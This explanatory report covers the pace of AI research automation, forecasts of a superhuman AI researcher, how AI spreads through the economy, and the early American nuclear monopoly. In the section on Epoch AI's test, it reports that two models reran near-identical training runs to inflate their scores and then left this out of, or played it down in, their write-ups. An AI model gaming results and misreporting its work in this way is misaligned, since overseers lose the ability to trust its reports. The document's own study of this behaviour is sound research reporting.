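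METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Readers cannot check the finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

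METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look more impressive, and the index is weighted towards tasks whose answers are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

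OpenAI published its own figures two weeks later and found a much smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure for the industry since late 2024, which is 14 points a year. OpenAI's comparison differs from METR's because its baseline starts after the industry's pace of progress more than doubled in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while METR's starts before. If Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to benefit from reasoning models, some of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up.

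### Research that AI leads and research it cannot do alone

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development AI was doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one:

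- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient.
- 2: AI assists, and a person does most of the work and reviews everything.
- 3: AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction.
- 4: AI leads, completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.
- 5: AI works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic's own models rated AI's role in the company's work, using Slack messages and other internal records. They estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. By their ratings, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did not reach the top level in any area.

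The rise is striking, but a 26% share of the work does not imply a 26% share of the progress, because AI may lead many routine tasks while people still make the few decisions that matter most. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and Anthropic's models were in effect rating their own contribution.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's more direct test of whether AI can do research alone. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published after the models' training data ended. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its mistakes. The models had no internet access, so they had to think of an idea, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

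GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, so the researchers reduced the score to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied the method from earlier techniques in its existing knowledge. Claude Fable 5 scored 2%, effectively no improvement, according to Owen's full report.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, so luck looked like progress. Their records show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If people have to check every result, a chain reaction in AI research can go no faster than the checking.

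Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human researchers' paper in their training data. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed attempts. Neither matched the original, so carrying out the idea was also difficult.

An earlier test by Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, had a similar result. They gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original projects' researchers rejected both resulting papers.

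### How all of this can be true

METR measured how fast a company improves its models when thousands of skilled people use AI, while Epoch AI measured what a model can do with nobody to tell it that an idea is bad. A company can improve its models twice as fast even if no AI system can replace a researcher, just as factories produced more with electric motors long before any could run without workers. METR also included Anthropic's newest models, which were probably better than the ones Epoch AI tested.

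OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the same mixture within one company. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of this rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to give them. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

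OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the 12 times in Anthropic's polls. Staff would give up a smaller share of computing power than of headcount, which suggests that many researchers already feel a shortage of chips more than of colleagues.

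The ideas still came mostly from people. According to Infobae's article on the OpenAI report (2026), researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One credited the agent with key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until the agent suggested a change.

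AI may therefore be speeding up the easier kind of research. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts two cases. In January 2026, an AI method made a piece of low-level code for the biology program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. Expert engineers said its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed. In October 2024, people trying to train a small language model as fast as possible cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes with Muon, a new training algorithm that came from original research. If most of the easy improvements are of the first kind, AI could use them up very quickly, and further progress would then have to wait until someone made another discovery like Muon.

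In a post that not all of his colleagues agree with, METR's Thomas Kwa used code output to look for such a bottleneck. He considers engineers who spend half their time coding and half on other work, and who need both in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time, he reasons, they could do only twice as much of the other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. Anthropic's code output has risen much more than that. Either the other work limits engineers less than he supposes here, or much of the extra code is worth little. A team might, for example, test many more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

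### A forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecast forward sharply because of the METR report. In August 2026, its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This means an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect such an AI in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

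They reached their starting point by taking METR's estimates at face value. If the pace of progress has roughly doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They were surprised that their own model had been too slow. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the chance of an effect this large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

They stress that this is a much bigger change than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. In the feedback model, research effort would have to rise to 2.4 times its previous level if a is 0.6, and to 3.8 times if a is 0.4. The true increase may be larger, because some progress comes from bigger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up directly. If half of progress comes from bigger runs, the half that comes from software must have become 2.4 times as fast for the total to become 1.7 times as fast.

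The forecasters then estimated a date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
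| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if an explosion occurs | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because these methods draw on overlapping evidence, most of it from Anthropic, so an error in METR's estimate would affect several of them at once. The earliest date also depends on a questionable step. The forecasters kept only the model runs that reached a 1.7-times speed-up, which their model had made very unlikely, so they selected the fastest futures it could produce. If the speed-up had some other cause, such as a temporary improvement in training methods, those runs would be a poor guide. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a smaller effect in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

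Mowshowitz takes the danger very seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome and not just a real possibility. He also notes that the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months, so anyone who completely changed their mind in November had probably been ignoring earlier evidence.

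### Faster research without an explosion

Sceptics reply that research on well-specified tasks can speed up a lot without setting off a chain reaction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports several reasons for this view. Past gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. Tests are often simpler than real work, and being better at AI research might not be enough to produce runaway growth.

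The feedback model supports part of this reply. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 and no explosion is possible. If AI then suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, progress still becomes two and a half times as fast, which is a larger acceleration than METR's central estimate. So a doubling of speed while AI is taking over the work is weak evidence about what will happen once it has taken over.

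Less reassuringly, such a fizzle could still make software far more efficient. In this example, each later doubling takes about 7% longer, and growth returns to its old pace only once software is 10,000 times as efficient. The people affected might not care that the change fell short of the threshold.

AI may improve more slowly at choosing a promising research direction than at well-specified tasks, because a computer can't check whether the choice was right. The model assumes that each doubling of A also doubles research effort. If each doubling multiplied effort by only about 1.4, the ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Epoch AI's test suggests that models in mid-2026 were still much better at solving set problems than at doing original research. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, although one of them had no confidence that this would last.

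Fermi's team could watch the pile approach the threshold by counting neutrons as they added each layer. The nearest equivalent for AI would be tracking how long each doubling of software efficiency takes, how much of the research AI is doing, and how many chips it has. If doublings kept getting shorter on much the same hardware after AI was already doing almost all the work, that would be strong evidence of a ratio above 1. Anthropic showed METR historical data on both software efficiency and computing power, but the public version of the report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most useful.

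## How fast capable AI changes the economy

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Hospitals and law firms may not be changing twice as fast, because developers have to build products on a new model, workers have to learn to use them, and employers have to rearrange work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Others think AI will eventually do so much of the work that the economy could double in size about once a year.

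### Four stages and what slows each one

Narayanan and Kapoor start from older research on how innovations spread, which separates invention, innovation and diffusion. They split diffusion in two, because a worker can learn to use a new tool much faster than an organisation or a law can change. Narayanan's slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay set out the four stages, here with his examples from software:

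| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | The last steps to a usable product, and reliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

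A model can be very capable and still make a poor product. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. In his July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan also distinguished capability from reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case somebody has to check everything it does. Most tests give both agents the same score. His team measured accuracy and reliability separately in models that three companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

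In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how product development and adoption can limit each other. Developers of an agent that books travel or drives a car can correct its failures only after they occur in real use. Collecting those failures takes time, and customers are reluctant to use a product that still makes expensive mistakes. Narayanan cites self-driving cars, which took decades, and thinks most AI agents will have to learn in a similar way, by doing real tasks inside organisations.

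Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan says it takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early. He speculates that if agents could write huge programs without serious bugs, it would make little sense for billions of people to share one piece of software. Companies might write their own programs in-house, and today's software industry might not be needed. A change like that would take more than installing an update. Some institutions also resist change for a very long time. In their guide to the framework, also in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the costs of not modernising it are enormous.

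Most of the obstacles lie outside the model, so a better model would not speed up the economy much. It also follows that the economy would keep changing for decades even if models stopped improving today. Narayanan accepts this, and thinks current AI already has the potential to transform the economy.

Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion from economic history in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology. He recalls that in the late 1990s many people expected the internet to transform the economy quickly, while some economists pointed out that steam, electricity and personal computers had each taken decades. Companies had to reorganise their processes and build up complementary equipment and skills before they got much value from these technologies. Hanson thinks the economists were basically right about the internet and expects AI to follow the same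 course. He accepts that millions of people already pay for AI, but expects it to take decades to noticeably affect the growth of national output or the share of people who work.

Hanson says he isn't following the technical details of AI closely and doesn't need to. An impressive new model therefore wouldn't easily undermine his argument, but the argument depends entirely on AI resembling earlier technologies such as steam engines and computers, which were tools that people had to reorganise their work around. If AI could take over whole jobs, or do the reorganising, the earlier delays would be a much weaker guide.

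### Ordinary work or research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett say they think AI will change the economy most by doing ordinary work. Many AI executives instead expect AI to change the world mainly through scientific research. Erdil and Barnett think growth could still become at least ten times faster than today. On their view, the change will be as broad as the Industrial Revolution and far quicker.

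Output per hour in the United States grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Company-funded research accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of this and public research for about the same, which together is roughly 20% of the growth. About half came from giving each worker more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. One argument from these figures is that anyone who wanted to create as much value as possible would automate the work that costs the most.

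Erdil and Barnett also argue that research takes more than the pure reasoning AI is good at. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only 6 need nothing beyond reasoning, writing or mathematics. The most important task on the list was handling toxic materials safely. By the time AI can do all 14, it should also be able to do many easier jobs, so they expect several waves of automation, which everybody will notice, before AI speeds up science dramatically.

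The 20% figure probably understates what research contributed. Companies buy new machines partly because somebody has invented better ones, so some of the growth from equipment also depends on research. In the standard growth model, the lasting effect of an improvement in technology is its direct effect divided by labour's weight in production. Erdil and Barnett put that weight at about 0.6, so the 0.4 points from research would eventually add about 0.67 points, or 35% of the total, which is still a minority. But we can't tell from past shares what would happen if research became vastly cheaper, just as people couldn't tell from steam's small share of income how hard it would later be to replace.

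The argument about order looks weaker for research on AI itself. AI researchers don't handle toxic materials, few laws restrict their work, and a bad idea usually wastes only some computing time. AI companies also have good reason to automate this job early, since they know it better than any other and pay very high salaries for it. Evidence from 2026 supports this. Anthropic's models estimated that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, while workers across the American economy used generative AI in about 6% of their working hours. The two measures are very different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that automation has gone further in AI research than in ordinary work.

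Erdil and Barnett could accept this and still be right about value, because faster AI research adds little to output until somebody uses the results. But whether AI automates AI research or ordinary work first would affect how much warning people get. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, told Narayanan that she worries most about a world in which companies use AI almost entirely to develop better AI. The economy would then look nearly normal until very late and change within a few years. If ordinary work comes first, the public and governments will have lived through years of disruption before growth takes off.

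### Machines that build more machines

Today's economy can't double every year, because its owners can build more machines but not more workers. A simple version of the usual formula, with Erdil and Barnett's weight for labour, is:

output = machines^0.4 × workers^0.6

If a country doubles its machines and its workforce stays the same, output rises by only 32%. After ten doublings it has 1,024 times as many machines but only 16 times the output, since there are too few people to run them. If robots and AI systems can do the workers' jobs, the country can double both parts at once, and output doubles as well. The returns to building more machines no longer diminish. Growth then depends on how quickly the machines can reproduce themselves:

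growth rate = (share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of machinery) − share of machinery that wears out

Suppose machines produce output equal to their own value in a year, their owners reinvest 80% of that output, and 10% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines would grow by 70% that year.

The physicist Damon Binder, who studies risks from AI and biology at the funder Coefficient Giving, tries to put real numbers on this process. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work. He argues that such an AI could also control robots, and that robots would be cheap because they use much the same parts as cars. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in:

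$30,000 / $30 = 1,000 hours

An investor would recover the cost of the robot in about six weeks if it worked day and night, or in 25 weeks if it worked 40 hours a week. This estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and the computing power that runs the AI, but even if these doubled the cost, the investor would recover it within a year.

A short payback time shows that companies would want robots, but how fast the economy could make them depends partly on how fast other industries could supply robot factories with steel, power and machine tools. To account for this, Binder uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He combines these with a method from the mathematician John von Neumann for finding the fastest rate at which a set of industries could grow if they supplied one another with everything they need.

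Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes this, because they are a small part of the total. Allowing for the time it takes to build things lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Binder assumes no new science and no superintelligence, so this growth does not depend on a chain reaction in which AI speeds up AI research.

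Growth would be slower at first, because hardly any of the necessary robots and factories exist yet. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, growing 19% a year, well short of what economists call explosive growth. In the first years, prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery, and factories might employ more people than before.

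Several inputs could slow the process. Binder considers:

- Oil: cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would double in closer to two years than one.
- Minerals: mining is only about 1% of output, so he thinks much higher costs would not slow growth a great deal.
- Tasks that only people can do: if these make up one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move into them, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people.
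- Regulation: governments could forbid the robots, but Binder expects some country to allow them and become much richer, which would put pressure on the rest.

The reply about human tasks works only if anybody can do the remaining tasks, but a country can't turn warehouse workers into nuclear engineers in a year, and some tasks take a fixed time however many people work on them. The larger weakness is Binder's premise that AI that can do every remote job will have the skills to run a robot. Erdil and Barnett's explanation of Moravec's paradox suggests that handling objects in cluttered places could be among the last things AI learns. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder himself says that current AI is not close to AGI and that he has failed to automate his own job.

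### Restrepo's model of essential work

How much a few hard-to-automate tasks can hold back growth depends on whether the economy needs more of them to keep growing. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic on economics, builds his model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) on this distinction. He calls work a "bottleneck" if output cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or if its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is "supplementary", meaning the economy can grow indefinitely even if the amount of it stays fixed. Examples might include crafts, hospitality and customer support.

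In the model, people and computers can both do any task:

work done = human work + (compute used / compute needed to match one unit of human work)

In Restrepo's model, AGI means that every task can be automated with a finite amount of computing power, though some tasks may need an enormous amount. Restrepo counts robots and energy as part of that computing power, so the model also covers physical work.

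He then proves that if compute keeps growing, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. The reasoning is that if humans kept one essential task to themselves, the economy would produce more and more of everything else and a fixed amount of that task. It would then pay to move some compute to the scarce task. When all essential work has been automated, and if for simplicity no supplementary work remains, output is:

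A × (compute + human work measured in compute)

Here A is a constant. People add to output in this economy but no longer limit it. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute. Wages no longer rise with output.

Research makes growth faster still. If AI also does all the scientific work, output grows at:

growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

The number β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows 20% a year and β is 2, output grows 30% a year. Restrepo emphasises that this isn't a singularity, because output growth would accelerate without limit only if compute growth did, but growth could still be explosive. He reports that the world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If compute kept growing at that pace after AI had taken over all essential work, output growth would be just below the usual threshold for explosive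 growth, even if research added nothing.

Binder's forecast is faster mainly because his automated factories build their own chips and power plants, while Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and does not ask what would limit it. Both results fail if even one essential task can't be automated at any price. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that there are many such tasks, because no amount of compute can complete a ten-year clinical trial in a week or pass a law. They would need to show that these tasks are essential to growth rather than supplementary, in Restrepo's terms. If new medicines are supplementary to the growth of factories and power plants, trials could stay slow while the rest of the economy doubled, but a task such as granting permission to build a power plant could hold up growth across the whole economy.

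Restrepo also describes two ways of getting there. When compute is scarce, employers automate tasks gradually as computers become cheap enough, and workers have time to move to other work. When compute is plentiful and methods are scarce, companies automate a task as soon as somebody finds out how, and the wages of the people who did it can fall suddenly. Headlines from Epoch AI (2026) suggest the second pattern is possible. They report that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year and that the computing power now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, though those agents may not be able to do the workers' jobs.

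### How far AI has spread

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has spread much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but electricity did not supply half their power until 1919. Personal computers reached 20% adoption in three years, while generative AI reached nearly 40% in two, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. By August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, 54.6% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, Quality Digest reports.

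These comparisons favor AI, because buying a computer or rewiring a factory costs much more than opening a website. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They also distinguish access to a technology from its diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI added its first reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, in oliviahelens, objects that surveys of adults leave out AI that runs inside companies' own software and probably miss the heaviest users. Such surveys miss more as AI does more by itself, because people's answers about their working hours don't include an agent that works overnight.

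The best regular figures on companies' AI use come from the US Census Bureau. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The figure for the first half of 2025 was about 9%, but it isn't directly comparable because the bureau changed its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function, including marketing and accounts.

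The question's wording can change whether AI use appears to be rising or falling. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old wording and estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighting each firm by its number of employees, had fallen to 11%. A few months later, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used the new wording and estimated 32%.

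Other surveys give higher figures still because their respondents are different. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, ask American workers whether they use generative AI at work. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports a study of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of former participants in a Goldman Sachs training programme, who are probably keener on new technology than most owners. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation.

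| Who answered | Use AI | How deeply |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, winter 2025–26 | 18%, or 32% weighted by employees | – |
| Employed US adults, spring 2026 | 45% | AI assists with 6.3% of all working hours |
| Firms in four countries, winter 2025–26 | 69% | Executives use it 1.5 hours a week |
| Goldman Sachs programme alumni, August 2026 | 86% | 15% have fully built it into their core operations |
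| US small-business workers | About 50% | 6% of users automate whole workflows with little human involvement |

In every survey that asks about both, many more people have AI tools than have changed their work to suit them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts would also have counted as adopters. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds the same pattern across different kinds of work. In over four-fifths of occupations, at least one in five workers uses AI. For over two-fifths of job tasks, at least one in five of the people who do the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half for under 3% of tasks.

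Revenue is a useful check on how much AI is being used, because people rarely pay for something they don't use. In late November 2025, Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year, compared with about $650 billion needed to justify the spending on AI. The $50 billion is less than 0.1% of world output. Revenue could grow several times over and still be small compared with the wages companies pay.

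### Productivity and jobs in 2026

American workers say that AI saves them time, though not much on average. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of all working hours saved rose from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure is just under an hour of a 40-hour week, averaged over AI users and non-users. If workers had turned all the extra time into output, the increase would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. These figures rely on workers' own estimates, and some workers take part of the saved time as longer breaks.

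Official productivity figures have improved by more than this. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate for a single quarter, which is very noisy, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1%. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. These rates are nothing like explosive growth, and AI can't explain all of the improvement because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT.

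Comparing industries gives better evidence that AI has contributed to productivity. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that industries that adopted more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years, to a similar degree in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused this. Productive industries may be quicker to try new technology. In the survey of 6,000 firms, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to add 1.4% over the next three, but 60% expected no effect, and most of the average came from a minority who expected large gains.

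The effect on jobs is also hard to find. More than 90% of the same executives reported no effect on employment. Among owners who use AI in the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% said it had not changed their workforce, 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added them. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and employment across industries.

American executives and employees disagree about whether AI will cut or add jobs, but neither group expects anything close to mass unemployment. According to @IT, the American executives in the four-country survey expected AI to reduce employment by 1.2% over the next three years, while about 3,000 American employees who answered the same question expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

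Narayanan and Kapoor would predict the small effects seen so far, but a much faster change would also have small effects early on. The data can't yet show whether the change will take 30 years or five.

Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will remove many jobs. He notes that the number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that people should stop training them, and that employment of translators has been roughly stable although AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Cheaper translation led people to translate more. These cases show that a job can survive when AI is able to do some of its tasks, but they are not evidence about what happens when AI can do all of them, including the new ones that extra demand creates.

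### When the bottleneck moves

Narayanan thinks software engineers have kept their jobs because writing code was only about a third of their work. They also have to decide what to build, test the program, fit it into customers' systems and take responsibility for it. If coding took no time and the rest took as long as before, engineers would finish their work only one and a half times as fast. He suspects this other work is growing, because more code means more to plan and check.

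Narayanan notes that AI has made lawsuits much easier to file, which gives lawyers more work. If courts cannot hear more cases, the extra filings only lengthen the queue. In their guide, he and Kapoor add that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that AI may help everyone produce more without much benefit to society. The hours AI saves are therefore a poor measure of how much faster a whole field is moving.

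Narayanan, whose team tests AI agents, has seen a similar shift in his field, from building systems to evaluating them. Each time a general-purpose model improves, someone has to retest whether lawyers or journalists can rely on it. He thinks this work is hard to automate, so better models create more of it.

None of these bottlenecks has to be permanent. AI can write and test programs, and it could help judges and clerks get through more cases. As with steam, the gains can come quickly once somebody speeds up the slow step. These examples support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better AI takes time to have an effect, but they don't show that the delay must last for decades.

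### Whether AI can speed its own adoption

The best reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies is that it might be able to do something like redesign the workplace around itself, which an electric motor could not do in a factory. Hanson quotes the business researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI's effects to come sooner because people can get it over the internet and use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that getting economic value from AI takes much more than that, and that many companies have found it hard.

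Binder makes a stronger version of McAfee's argument. He writes that AGI would spread less like cars or trains and more like a new supply of skilled workers. A company that hires an experienced accountant does not have to redesign its office first, because the accountant learns how the company works. AI that could do the same would remove much of the need for reorganisation. He also thinks a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the delay is a few years, but it doesn't address the possibility of a 30-year delay.

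AI seems best placed to weaken the limits in the middle of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages. It can write the code that connects a model to a company's old databases and teach workers how to use the model. It can do much less about the law, professional liability or an employee who has good reasons not to cooperate. In 2025, AI developers themselves relied on people to integrate their models. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how OpenAI sent its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations.

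If AI were already speeding its own adoption, use should be rising faster as models improve. There is some sign of this. The share of American workers who use generative AI in their jobs rose by 4 percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and by another 8 in the next three quarters. But so far, the time workers spend using AI has grown much more slowly than the models' abilities. Between late 2024 and early 2026, METR's estimate of the best models' time horizon increased 18-fold. Over a similar period, the share of working hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

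Narayanan told Cotra he would change his mind if AI could learn from games and simulations and then do messy real tasks, because developers would no longer have to wait for it to fail in real organisations. An agent that could reliably plan a wedding would also change his mind, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, since he expects costs to fall quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on unfamiliar games but did far worse on a test of business automation, so its skill at games has not yet carried over to office work to the degree he described.

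AI might also spread through new companies rather than old ones. Like the Keating Wheel Company, which had no shafts to remove, a company founded today can plan all its work around AI. If such companies are much cheaper to run, they could take customers from older ones that are still deciding what to do, and the economy would reorganise without most managers having to change their minds. This could happen quickly in software, marketing or online retail, where a new company can find customers within months. It would take much longer in health care, electricity or government, where a newcomer needs licences, buildings or a change in the law before it can compete.

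## How long a lead in AI lasts and what it is worth

A government that wants military power from a new technology might not have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganise. The usual example is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. The United States gained surprisingly little from those four years, and people still disagree about whether it could have gained more.

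### The American monopoly

At first the United States had very few atomic bombs. The official totals in the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* stay low until 1948, as do the higher totals in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| End of year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
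| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

According to the military news site Sandboxx, the Manhattan Project expected to make seven bombs a month but made about three at best, and production slowed further after the war. Each bomb weighed around 10,000 pounds, so only the largest bombers could carry one, and most of those could not reach Soviet cities without bases abroad. Civilians at the Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs locked up. The bomber crews would have needed five to six days to get ready, collect the weapons and fly to a forward base, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

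The war plans called for far more bombs than this arsenal held. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes a 1946 plan to drop 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the United States had nine. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile and assumed it was large. A plan of early 1949 called for 133 bombs on 70 industrial centres, but the official total a few weeks earlier had been 50. The 1946 planners expected to lose up to 35% of the bombers. If all those losses had occurred before the bombers reached their targets, only about 32 of the 50 bombs would have arrived.

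The fifty atomic bombs in the American arsenal of 1948 would have done terrible damage, but Germany had survived much more. The Hiroshima bomb did as much damage as 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs. At that rate, the 1948 arsenal would have equaled about 105,000 tons, or perhaps 150,000 allowing for the greater power of the newer bombs. The Allies had dropped about 1.36 million tons on Germany, which kept fighting until their armies occupied it.

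Some people nevertheless wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should be ready to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. General George Kenney, who ran the American bomber force until 1948, wrote that an attack would not really be preventive "because we are already at war". His successor, Curtis LeMay, didn't propose attacking at once, but he didn't want to wait for the enemy to strike first. Dwight Eisenhower heard the case for preventive war again as president in 1953 and dismissed it. He said there weren't enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets".

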